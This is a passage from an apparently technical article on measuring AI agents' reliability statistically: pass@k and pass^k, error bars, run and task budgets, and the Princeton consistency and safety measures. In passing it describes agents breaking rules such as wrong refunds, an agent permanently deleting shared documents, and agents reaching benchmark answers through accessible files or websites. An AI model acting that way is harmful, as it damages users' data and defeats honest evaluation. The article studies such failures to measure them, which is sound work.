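| Consulting support | 45.7% | 54.5% |
| Retail | 64.0% | 67.9% |
| Bank support | 47.9% | 62.4% |

Neither pass@5 nor pass@20 changed significantly after training, as the 95% confidence intervals for both differences included zero. Milletarì and Kundu report higher point estimates for pass^k after training but no significance test. They conclude that training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve, without substantially extending the range of tasks it could solve.

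That reading is plausible, but pass@20 is poorly suited to detecting improvement here. The original model already solved 89.3% of the tasks at least once in 20 runs, so the score had little room to rise. Pass@20 also changes little when the agent gets better at tasks it already solves sometimes. If training raises the success probability on a task from 0.2 to 0.4, pass@1 rises by 20 points and pass@5 by 25, but pass@20 only goes from 98.8% to nearly 100%. Pass^5 is most sensitive to changes when the success probability is already high. An improvement from 0.8 to 0.95 raises it from 33% to 77%.

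Although the averages rose, the observed success rate fell on 126 of the 507 tasks. It rose on 291 and stayed the same on 90. Many of these changes will be noise, but a team that cares about particular tasks would want to look at the larger drops.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning may raise pass@1 while reducing the share of problems that a model can solve at least once in many tries. It therefore recommends reporting pass@k at several values of $k$, from 1 to 256.

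### Retrying without a reliable verifier

Pass@k overstates how useful an agent is when nobody can recognise its successes in deployment. The benchmark checks each run against the correct final state of the database, but a company using the agent doesn't have that state, because working it out is the agent's job. Li, Ko and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs from 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had changed something in the databases and ended the conversation normally. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error. A harness that retried only after a visible problem would have accepted most of these failures. Before retrying, it would also have had to undo the wrong changes, which the benchmark does automatically.

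An imperfect verifier can recover part of the benefit of multiple runs. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) treats pass@k as a ceiling, which a system reaches only if its verifier always picks a correct answer when there is one. The generation-verification gap is the difference between that ceiling and the system's success rate. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports an example with 36 sets of candidate runs in which the choice of run mattered. A language model that scored the candidates earned credit on 24 sets, while an agent that used the same underlying model to run checks on the results earned credit on 30.

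If a verifier accepts some wrong answers, more retries may not raise an agent's accuracy to its pass@k. Suppose an agent succeeds on 20% of tries, and its verifier accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. Each try then has a 20% chance of producing a correct accepted answer and an 8% chance (0.8 × 0.1) of producing a wrong one. The agent's pass@20 is 98.8%, but if it stops at the first accepted answer, that answer is correct with probability 0.2/0.28, or 71%, however many tries it gets.

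In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that weaker models more often produced wrong solutions that passed the tests on two sets of short coding problems. When they counted the harm from accepting such solutions, the best number of tries was often below 10. Evaluators who report pass@k should therefore say what would check solutions in deployment and, where possible, measure the success rate with that verifier.

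### Choosing k

Pass^k, by contrast, falls towards zero as $k$ grows unless the agent always succeeds on at least some tasks. An agent with a 99% success rate on a task has a pass^20 of 82%, a pass^100 of 37% and a pass^500 of 0.7%. An evaluator could therefore make almost any agent look unreliable by choosing a large enough $k$.

The arithmetic is still right for someone who needs 500 successes in a row. The evaluator must therefore choose $k$ to suit the intended use. If a process runs every working day and one failure ruins the month's accounts, $k$ should be about 20. Scores with different values of $k$ aren't comparable, so comparing the pass^8 from τ-bench with the pass^20 from Thinkingbox wouldn't show whether agents have become more consistent, even if the tasks were the same. Plotting pass^k for several values of $k$ avoids tying the result to one choice.

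Many uses don't require choosing a $k$. If each failure does about the same harm and doesn't affect other work, the expected harm depends only on pass@1. Over 1,000 requests spread evenly across the Thinkingbox tasks, GPT-6 Astra would fail about 417 times and Kimi K3 about 426 times, even though their pass^20 scores are very different. That difference matters if a company can act on it, for example by learning which tasks to give to people, since GPT-6 Astra fails mostly on the same ones.

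### No failures in N runs

An agent that passes every run may still fail later. If its true failure rate on a task is $q$, the chance of $N$ successes in a row is $(1-q)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$q_{\text{max}} = 1-0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

The approximation is known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. It is slightly too cautious for small $N$. After 10 successes in 10 runs, the rule gives a bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. After 20 successes in 20 runs, the rule gives 15% and the exact bound is 14%. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, calculates that it takes 29 runs without a failure to bring the bound below 10%, 299 to bring it below 1% and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%.

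Claude Opus 5 passed 241 Thinkingbox tasks in all 20 runs, but it may still fail some of them occasionally. An agent that fails a task 5% of the time has a 36% chance of passing it 20 times in a row. The usual standard error doesn't capture this uncertainty because, as Milletarì and Kundu note, it is zero whenever the observed success rate is 0 or 1.

The same calculation applies to safety tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts. A test with 313 prompts would find no harmful output 73% of the time. Evaluators can report an upper bound on the failure rate alongside a clean result without running more tests. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports a failure rate between 0 and 0.00053% for models that made no errors on a million variations of a school mathematics problem.

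These bounds assume that the runs are independent and that the test conditions match those in which people will use the agent. Twenty successful runs on one afternoon with one cooperative simulated user are weak evidence of how often the agent will fail with impatient customers or a slow database.

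## How many tasks and runs a comparison needs

An evaluator who wants a more precise score can run the agent more often on the same tasks or add new tasks. The better choice depends on what the score should describe. A company that reruns its own test suite before each release may care only about the success rate on those tasks, which it can measure as precisely as it likes with enough runs. A company that uses SWE-bench Verified to choose a coding agent cares about the tasks in its own code. Even with many runs per benchmark task, it will remain uncertain about tasks that nobody has tried, and only a larger sample of tasks reduces that uncertainty.

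Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that evaluators usually want to know about the wider population of tasks. Wang considers a fixed set the right target only in special cases, such as a driving test with published questions or a famous open problem. Wang therefore calls the confidence intervals in the original Terminal-Bench paper incorrect, because they reflect only the variation between runs. Those intervals are reasonable for the score on Terminal-Bench's own set of fewer than 100 tasks, but too narrow for a claim about command-line work in general.

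Computing a standard error for the wider population of tasks involves treating the benchmark as a random sample from it. Milletarì and Kundu point out that this is a modelling assumption. Benchmark builders often pick tasks deliberately, and extra runs can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

### The variance of a mean score

Suppose a benchmark has $M$ tasks, drawn independently from the population, and the agent runs $N$ times on each. As before, $p_i$ is the true success probability on task $i$, $\sigma_b^2$ is the between-task variance, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the within-task variance, which is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$.

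The observed success rate on one task differs from $p_i$ by run-to-run noise, which has variance $p_i(1-p_i)/N$. Since $p_i$ also varies from task to task, the observed rate on a randomly chosen task has variance $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/N$. Averaging over $M$ independent tasks divides this by $M$:

$$\text{Var}(\text{mean score}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{NM}.$$

The standard error is the square root of this variance, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If the score is meant to describe only this fixed set of tasks, the first term of the variance is dropped.

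*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses an example in which tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the between-task variance is 1/12 and the within-task variance is 1/6. The table gives the resulting standard errors in percentage points.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error for these tasks | Standard error for the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
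| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The two designs with 500 runs measure the score on their own tasks equally well, but the one with more tasks estimates the population score much more precisely. Even 5,000 runs spread over 100 tasks give a less precise population estimate than one run on each of 500 tasks. The first few repeats help most. In Miller's example, a second run per task cuts the variance of the population estimate by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

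New tasks are expensive, though, because someone has to write each one, build its environment and check its verifier. If creating a task costs $c$ times as much as one run, about $\sqrt{c\,\sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2}$ runs per task gives the most precise population estimate for a given budget. With Miller's variances, that is 10 runs per task when creating a task costs as much as 50 runs.

Lowering the temperature to reduce the number of repeat runs can backfire. Miller considers true-or-false questions that a model answers with a single token. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every success probability above one half becomes 1 and every one below becomes 0. The within-task variance falls to zero, but the between-task variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs cannot reduce it.

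Evaluators can estimate both standard errors from the observed success rates $\hat p_i$ and their mean $\bar p$:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{population}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i(\hat p_i-\bar p)^2}{M(M-1)}}, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{these tasks}} = \frac{1}{M}\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}{N-1}}.$$

The first already includes run-to-run noise, because that noise spreads out the observed rates. The second needs at least two runs per task. Many evaluators instead calculate one overall score for each run of the benchmark and take the standard deviation of those scores, which wastes information. Wang shows that with 100 tasks, a 50% chance of success on each and five runs, the variance estimate from the five overall scores is typically off by about 70%, compared with about 3% for the estimate from task-level results.

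### Counting repeated runs as new tasks

Twenty runs on each of 20 tasks produce 400 results, but treating them as results from 400 separate tasks makes the standard error too small. Milletarì and Kundu showed this in a simulation, drawing the 20 success probabilities evenly from 0 to 1. The mean score was 0.4825 either way, but its standard error was 0.073 when they grouped the runs by task and 0.025 when they pooled all 400 results. The correct 95% interval is about 34% to 63%, while the pooled one is 43% to 53%.

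Pooling also gives the wrong standard error for the fixed set of tasks, where the correct value was 0.020. Adding more runs on the same 20 tasks keeps shrinking the pooled standard error towards zero, even though the evaluator learns nothing about any other task.

The size of the mistake depends on the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks. Pooling makes the population standard error too small by a factor of

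$$\sqrt{1+(N-1)\,\text{ICC}}.$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Agents' Last Exam, with an ICC of 0.78 and five runs per task, the factor is 2.0, so pooling the runs would have halved the error bar.

### Tasks that share a source

Different tasks can also overlap in what they measure. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 code repositories, and an agent that does well on one Django task may do well on others. The same formula applies if the number of tasks per source replaces $N$ and the correlation between tasks from one source replaces the ICC.

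Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of drawing problems from few sources on two benchmarks. GSM-Symbolic generates variants of school mathematics problems from templates, for example by changing the numbers. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates and 9.2 points for ten variants of each of ten templates. The effect is smaller on SWE-bench because tasks from the same repository are much less alike than variants of the same template. Scores on 40 randomly chosen tasks had a standard deviation of 7.1 points, compared with 9.0 for 20 tasks from each of two repositories. The 40 tasks from two repositories gave a score about as precise as 26 randomly chosen tasks would.

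Evaluators can often plan for this before running anything. Qiu used the public results of ten earlier SWE-bench submissions to predict the typical increase in standard deviation for 119 others to within 3%, as long as the sample included at least two repositories. Individual agents varied more, so a team should recalculate the correlation from its own results afterwards.

### Runs needed on a fixed benchmark

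Suppose two agents each complete $n$ full runs of the same benchmark, and each agent's score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs. Each agent's average score has variance $\sigma^2/n$, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$.

An evaluator who wants a false alarm no more than 5% of the time should announce a difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true difference $\delta$ must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting $\delta = (1.96+0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

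$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Bjarnason and colleagues measured a median $\sigma$ of 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified. Detecting a 2-point difference then requires $n = 2 \times 2.25 \times 7.84 / 4 = 8.8$, or 9 full runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference requires 36. Across the range of $\sigma$ they observed (0.7 to 1.8 points), detecting a 1-point difference takes between 8 and 51 runs. Raising the chance of detection from 80% to 95% increases the runs needed for a 2-point difference from 9 to 15.

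Testing two agents nine times each on 500 tasks takes 9,000 agent runs. At the study's average of about 426,000 tokens per run, establishing a 2-point difference takes about 3.8 billion tokens.

The formula assumes that $\sigma$ is known. An evaluator who estimates it from the nine overall scores needs about ten runs, but using the task-level estimate described above makes this correction almost unnecessary. The formula also assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues tested this for their 12 configurations and found a significant departure from normality in only one, although ten runs are too few to detect a mild departure.

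These figures apply only to the fixed benchmark. $\sigma$ measures how much the score changes when the same 500 tasks are run again, so a significant result means one agent is better on those 500 tasks. It doesn't establish that the agent would be better on another 500 tasks of the same kind.

### Comparing agents on the same tasks

For claims about the population, two agents should attempt the same tasks, and the analysis should compare their results task by task. Otherwise, one agent may score higher because it happened to get easier tasks.

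Suppose two agents attempt 100 tasks once each. Both solve 45, only the first solves 15, only the second solves 5, and neither solves 35. The first agent scores 60% and the second 50%. If we treat the scores as coming from unrelated samples, their standard errors are 4.9 and 5.0 points, which combine to 7.0 points for the difference. The 95% interval for the 10-point lead then runs from −4 to 24 points, so the comparison is inconclusive.

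The paired analysis gives each task a difference of 1, 0 or −1. The standard deviation of these differences is 0.44, and dividing by $\sqrt{100}$ gives a standard error of 4.4 points. The interval now runs from about 1 to 19 points, because the 80 tasks on which the agents agree no longer add noise. With repeated runs, each task's difference is between the two agents' success rates on that task, and the rest of the method is the same.

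Pairing removes the effect of task difficulty that the agents share, and repetition removes run-to-run noise, so the two work best together. Wang estimated that the smallest significant difference between typical models on the 164 problems of HumanEval was 11 points with neither method, 8 with either one alone, and 2 to 4 with both. Wang also found that, for paired results from a single run per task, the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of one model's score on most benchmarks.

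Miller extends the sample-size formula to paired comparisons on a population. If each agent runs $N$ times per task, the number of tasks needed is

$$M = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/N+\sigma_B^2/N\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the agents' within-task variances, and $\omega^2$ is the variance across tasks of the true difference between the agents. $\omega^2$ is zero if one agent is better by the same amount on every task, and large if each agent is much better than the other on some tasks.

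In Miller's example, both agents' success probabilities are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5. $\omega^2$ is therefore 1/12, although Miller uses 1/9, apparently because of an arithmetic error. With 1/12, increasing the runs from 1 to 10 on 198 questions lowers the detectable difference from 12.8 to 6.8 points, compared with Miller's 13.2 and 7.5. The table uses the same assumptions for a benchmark of 500 tasks and shows the smallest difference, in points, that an evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting.

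| Runs per task for each agent | On these 500 tasks | In the population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 8.1 |
| 9 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| 36 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.6 |

After nine runs, further repetition barely improves the population estimate. But the last column depends heavily on how similar the agents are. For two versions of one agent with a correlation of 0.95, the smallest detectable difference would be 2.7 points with nine runs and 1.1 points with unlimited runs. Wang found such a case on SWE-bench Verified, in two training runs that started from the same model. The uncertainty from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of that from sampling answers. Repetition is therefore useful for a team testing a small change to its own agent, and less so for a buyer choosing between agents from different companies.

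A paired standard error can still measure uncertainty only for the fixed set of tasks. On the 98 retail tasks in Thinkingbox, Qwen3.8-27B gained 3.9 points from reinforcement learning. Milletarì and Kundu give this gain a standard error of 0.8 points, compared with 4.1 and 4.2 for the scores before and after training. Run-to-run noise alone would produce a standard error of 0.8, and it also accounts for the paired standard errors in the benchmark's other four scenarios. The gain on these 98 tasks is therefore well established, but the uncertainty about the gain on retail tasks in general must be larger, because training helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

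### Confidence intervals by resampling

Evaluators can use the bootstrap for a score with no simple standard-error formula, such as the difference between two agents' pass^5. They draw $M$ tasks at random from the benchmark with replacement, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. They keep all of both agents' runs on each drawn task and recalculate the score. After perhaps 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated scores forms a 95% confidence interval.

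Resampling should draw whole tasks and keep each task's observed runs together. Drawing individual runs from the whole spreadsheet would repeat the pooling error, and redrawing the runs within each drawn task would count the run-to-run noise twice, since the observed task results already contain it. Variants of the same question should also stay together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases by resampling whole questions. The Python library *evalci* (2026) handles results paired by question and grouped by repeated run.

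Resampling whole sources works badly when there are few of them. In Qiu's tests on SWE-bench, intervals that should have contained the full benchmark score 95% of the time contained it 53% of the time when the sample came from two repositories, and never when it came from one. A sample from a single repository contains no information about differences between repositories, so those differences have to be estimated from earlier results.

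### Small benchmarks

The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the score relies on the normal approximation, which improves with the number of tasks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this interval on simulated benchmarks with known true scores. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%.

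The failure is easiest to see near 0% or 100%. If an agent passes 19 of 20 tasks, the normal approximation gives an interval from 85% to 105%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for a single pass/fail result per task. For an observed rate $\hat p$ on $M$ tasks, with $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2M} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{M}+\dfrac{z^2}{4M^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{M}}.$$

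For 19 passes in 20 tasks, this gives 76% to 99%.

Putting the total number of runs into the Wilson formula would again count repeated runs as separate tasks. Bowyer and colleagues offer a Bayesian method for questions in related groups, such as several questions about one text. It also suits repeated runs if each task is treated as a group. The method gives each group its own success probability, drawn from a shared distribution, and estimates that distribution from all the results. In their simulations with grouped questions, it was the only method whose intervals had the right coverage at every sample size. It had an advantage because they generated the data from the same model it assumes. When they tested it on data that didn't match its assumptions, its coverage was still generally no worse than that of the normal approximation.

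Miller recommends the normal approximation and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages. He has large question sets in mind, and suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000 questions. Many agent benchmarks have fewer than 100 tasks, and at that size the choice of method matters.

### Spending a limited budget

Running only some of a benchmark's tasks can save money, but a saving on one benchmark may not carry over to another. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed published results to find how many tasks would have supported the same decisions between agents as the full benchmark. When any lead counted, 15% of the tasks were enough on AppWorld and 25% on τ-bench, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of SWE-bench tasks, even 95% left more than a quarter of comparisons undecided. When only a lead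 of 10 points counted, 35% of the Lite tasks were enough.

An evaluator who needs to keep every task in the comparison can repeat a random subset. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, tried this on 880 coding tasks from LiveCodeBench. They wanted to estimate the average result of five planned runs per task, or 4,400 runs in all, but were limited to 1,100 runs. They ran every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time, choosing all the runs before seeing any results.

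The first 880 runs are enough to estimate the score, but the 220 pairs are needed to estimate how much it would change in another run. If the two runs disagreed in 33 pairs, for example, the disagreement rate would be 15% and the within-task variance half of that, 0.075. The score from a single run of all 880 tasks would then have a standard error of about 0.9 points for these tasks. Without the pairs, a cautious evaluator would have to allow for up to 1.7 points. Cheng and colleagues' intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 runs chosen at random from the full set in 15 of 16 model configurations. The median reduction was 31%.

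With a larger budget, it makes sense to concentrate runs on the tasks whose results vary most. For a fixed benchmark, the most precise allocation gives each task a number of runs proportional to $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$, where $p_i$ is the agent's success rate on task $i$. Suppose an agent has a 98% success rate on each of 80 tasks and 50% on each of another 20, and the budget allows 1,000 runs. Ten runs on every task give a standard error of 0.81 points. Seven runs on each of the 80 tasks and 22 on each of the other 20 reduce it to 0.67 points.

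A pilot can estimate the unknown success probabilities, but using its results both to set the number of further runs and to calculate the final score can bias that score. Suppose each task gets two pilot runs, tasks with mixed results get eight more, and the evaluator averages all the runs on each task. On a task with a 90% success rate, both pilot runs pass 81% of the time, and the task scores 100%. In another 18% of cases the results are mixed, and after eight more runs the average score is 82%. In the remaining 1%, both runs fail and the task scores zero. The expected score is therefore 95.8%, almost six points too high. A task with a 10% success rate would have an expected score of 4.2%, too low by the same amount. The errors cancel if easy and hard tasks balance, but an evaluator can't count on that.

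Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, avoid this bias by giving every task at least one new run after the pilot. They calculate the benchmark score separately for the pilot and for the later runs, then combine the two with a weight $w$ chosen in advance:

$$\text{score} = w \times \text{pilot score} + (1-w) \times \text{later score}.$$

Each part is right on average, so the combination is too. Before the evaluation, they also choose the pilot's length.

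A short pilot can also mislead when a task that sometimes fails happens to pass every pilot run. The task then appears to have no variance, so a simple rule based on observed variance gives it almost no further runs. Shen, Li and colleagues instead estimate each task's variance from both its own results and the overall pattern across tasks. In replays of 107 combinations of models and question sets, which used single answers rather than agent runs, their method reduced the variance by an average of 13% with 8 runs per task and 34% with 64. The simple rule never reduced it by more than 9%, even with settings chosen in hindsight. At 8 runs per task, the gain from their method was equivalent to little more than one extra run per task, and waiting for the pilot to finish cancelled out that gain in computing time.

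Adaptive allocation helps mainly with the score on a fixed benchmark, because it does not address the choice of tasks. It can also leave stable tasks with too few runs for other measures, such as an unbiased estimate of pass^5.

Teams should also not decide when to stop an evaluation based on whether the difference looks significant so far. If two agents are equally good and a team tests for a difference at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of runs, it will find a significant difference at least once about 14% of the time. Teams that want to stop early can use a sequential test, which sets a stricter threshold for each check to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

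## Measuring consistency beyond success and failure

Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k reduce each run to a pass or a fail. Passing runs can still differ in the agent's actions, their order and their cost, and failing runs can differ in how much damage they cause. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) gives the example of two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. When the first fails, it misnames a folder or misplaces a file, while the second has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

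Their framework borrows four dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It divides these into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

### Outcome consistency

If $\hat p_i$ is the observed success rate on task $i$ and there are $M$ tasks, outcome consistency is

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (2\hat p_i-1)^2.$$

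With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the runs agree, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Since $(2p-1)^2 = 1-4p(1-p)$, the score is the within-task variance on a different scale.

The score tends to be too high when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but it averages 0.2 with five runs and 0.5 with two. Scores from different numbers of runs therefore aren't comparable. Evaluators can correct for this by converting the score into the chance that two runs of the same task disagree, which is $\frac{1-C_{\text{out}}}{2}\cdot\frac{N}{N-1}$ for $N$ runs per task.

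Steady failure also gets the same score as steady success. If an agent's success rate on every task rises from 10% to 90%, its true outcome consistency stays at 0.64, while its pass^5 rises from almost zero to 59%. Outcome consistency therefore needs to appear next to the success rate.

### Actions, order and cost

Rabanser and colleagues compare the actions in each pair of runs in two ways. The first compares how often the agent used each type of action, such as searching or editing, regardless of order. The score is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence is 0 when both runs used each action type with the same frequency, and it grows as the frequencies differ more.

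The second comparison also accounts for the order of actions. It counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the average from 1. Suppose one run searches, reads, edits and tests, and another reads, searches, edits and tests. Their action frequencies match, so they score 1 on the first comparison. Turning one sequence into the other takes two changes, and each sequence has four actions, so they score 0.5 on the second.

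Resource consistency measures how much cost, time or the number of calls varies between runs. For each resource, the evaluator divides the standard deviation by the mean to get the coefficient of variation (CV), then calculates

$$C_{\text{res}} = e^{-\text{average CV}}.$$

If the standard deviation is 40% of the mean, the score is 0.67. Rabanser and colleagues use only successful runs for this score, so that runs that use few resources because they fail early aren't mistaken for efficient ones. The overall consistency score is the average of the outcome, trajectory and resource scores. The trajectory score is itself the average of the two action comparisons.

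### Robustness, predictability and safety

Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. Rabanser and colleagues changed three things separately. They had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways, with typos and abbreviations typical of real users. They altered the environment by renaming fields and changing date formats. They also injected faults such as timeouts into 20% of tool calls.

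The fault test was milder than that percentage suggests. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so the agent would see an error on only about 2% of calls. This may help explain why most models scored close to 1.

Predictability measures how well an agent's confidence predicts its success. After each task, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration compares confidence with the success rate among tasks with similar ratings. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. An agent that reports 70% confidence every time and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help users decide which results to check.

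The Brier score combines the two and serves as the overall predictability score. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). It depends partly on accuracy, because an agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a score equal to its success rate.

For safety, GPT-4o read the records of the runs and looked for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or opening an account without checking the customer's identity. Compliance is the share of tasks with no violation. Harm severity takes the worst violation in each remaining task, weights it at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and subtracts the average weight from 1. The combined score is

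$$S = 1-(1-S_{\text{comp}})(1-S_{\text{harm}}).$$

Princeton's page on Claude 3 Haiku, an older small model, lists a compliance score of 0.359 and a harm score of 0.300 on airline customer service. This means the model broke a rule on 64% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.70, which gives it a safety score of 0.55.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions, because averaging can hide rare disasters. The safety score can hide them too. An agent that commits the worst kind of violation on 1% of tasks and no violations on the rest scores 0.99, so anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent should look at the severe violations themselves.

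### What the Princeton results show

The final version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers tested them on 165 GAIA questions and 26 τ-bench airline tasks, after excluding 24 other airline tasks with known errors. They ran each task five times under normal conditions, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. Their announcement of the earlier preprint, *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, reports 500 benchmark runs in total.

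They conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose substantially. The table uses Princeton's GAIA results to compare two of the models.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.8% | 12.9% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Consistency of action types | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Consistency of action order | 0.53 | 0.55 |
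| Resource consistency | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Calibration | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Discrimination | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Brier score | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Robustness to faults | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to environment changes | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Robustness to rephrasing | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Compliance | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Harm severity | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Overall reliability (without safety) | 0.79 | 0.69 |

Claude 3 Haiku has higher outcome consistency than GPT-5.5 because it nearly always fails. Two of its runs would disagree on about 10% of questions, compared with 25% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's resource consistency of 0.61 corresponds to a standard deviation of about half the mean, which would make costs hard to budget.

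The scales make it hard to compare the trends in accuracy and overall reliability. Robustness, which makes up a third of the reliability score, was already close to 1 for many models and had little room to rise. Outcome consistency does not increase when a model goes from always failing a task to always completing it. The results for individual measures are easier to interpret. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and violations became rarer. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Rephrasing affected some models much more than others.

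Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents are more consistent across runs in which actions they take than in the order they take them. Across the 15 models, average scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 for action types and from 0.58 to 0.78 for order. Part of this gap comes from how the measures are defined, because two runs with the same sequence of actions must also have the same action frequencies, while runs with the same frequencies can still differ in order.

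Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* covers four models added after the preprint: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Princeton's page on GPT-5.5 gives it an overall consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench, compared with 0.61 on GAIA.

The group also corrected the outcome consistency formula, which had given 0 to every task with mixed results, whether the agent passed one of five runs or three of five. They also blocked several ways the agent could find the GAIA answers, including a file it could open and websites that host the benchmark. Scores from the preprint and the final version are therefore not comparable.

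The tracker doesn't yet cover the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, which got the same verdict in all 20 runs on 378 of the 507 Thinkingbox tasks. The lack of progress on consistency may therefore have ended.

### The same tools with different arguments

The Princeton trajectory measures compare types of action but not their details, so a $50 refund and a $500 refund count as the same. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured the consistency of tool choices separately from that of arguments (the values the agent passes to the tools). Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, performed 19 office tasks ten times each, for 1,140 runs. The ten simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models, which ran at temperature 1.

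Yagubyan compared the sequences of tools using the same edit-distance calculation as the Princeton study and found an average similarity of 0.87. For arguments, Yagubyan divided the number of values that two runs shared at each step by the number of distinct values across both runs. If two emails have the same recipient and subject but different text, they share two of four distinct values and score 0.5. Argument similarity averaged 0.69, and it fell to 0.52 on vague requests such as "Get me ready for the investor call." Of the pairs of runs that diverged, 60% did so within the first two steps.

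Yagubyan also checked whether consistency predicted success. Model and task combinations with a tool similarity of at least 0.90 produced correct results 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Argument consistency was not significantly related to success, and Yagubyan concluded that variation in arguments is harmless.

That conclusion is too broad. The scoring rules required certain tools, so skipping one lowered both a run's tool similarity and its correctness. The rules checked only a few key arguments, and only against loose patterns, which meant that many differences in arguments couldn't count as errors. The result fits tasks where an agent can word an email or a search query in several acceptable ways, but it wouldn't apply to the size of a payment.

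### Different medical orders with the same verdict

Differences in arguments matter when an agent orders medical tests and drugs. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) used 50 tasks from MedAgentBench, a benchmark built on a simulated hospital record system. They ran each task five times with each of two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, at temperatures of 0.05 and 0.7, for 1,000 runs in total. They compared the orders the agent submitted, including where it sent them.

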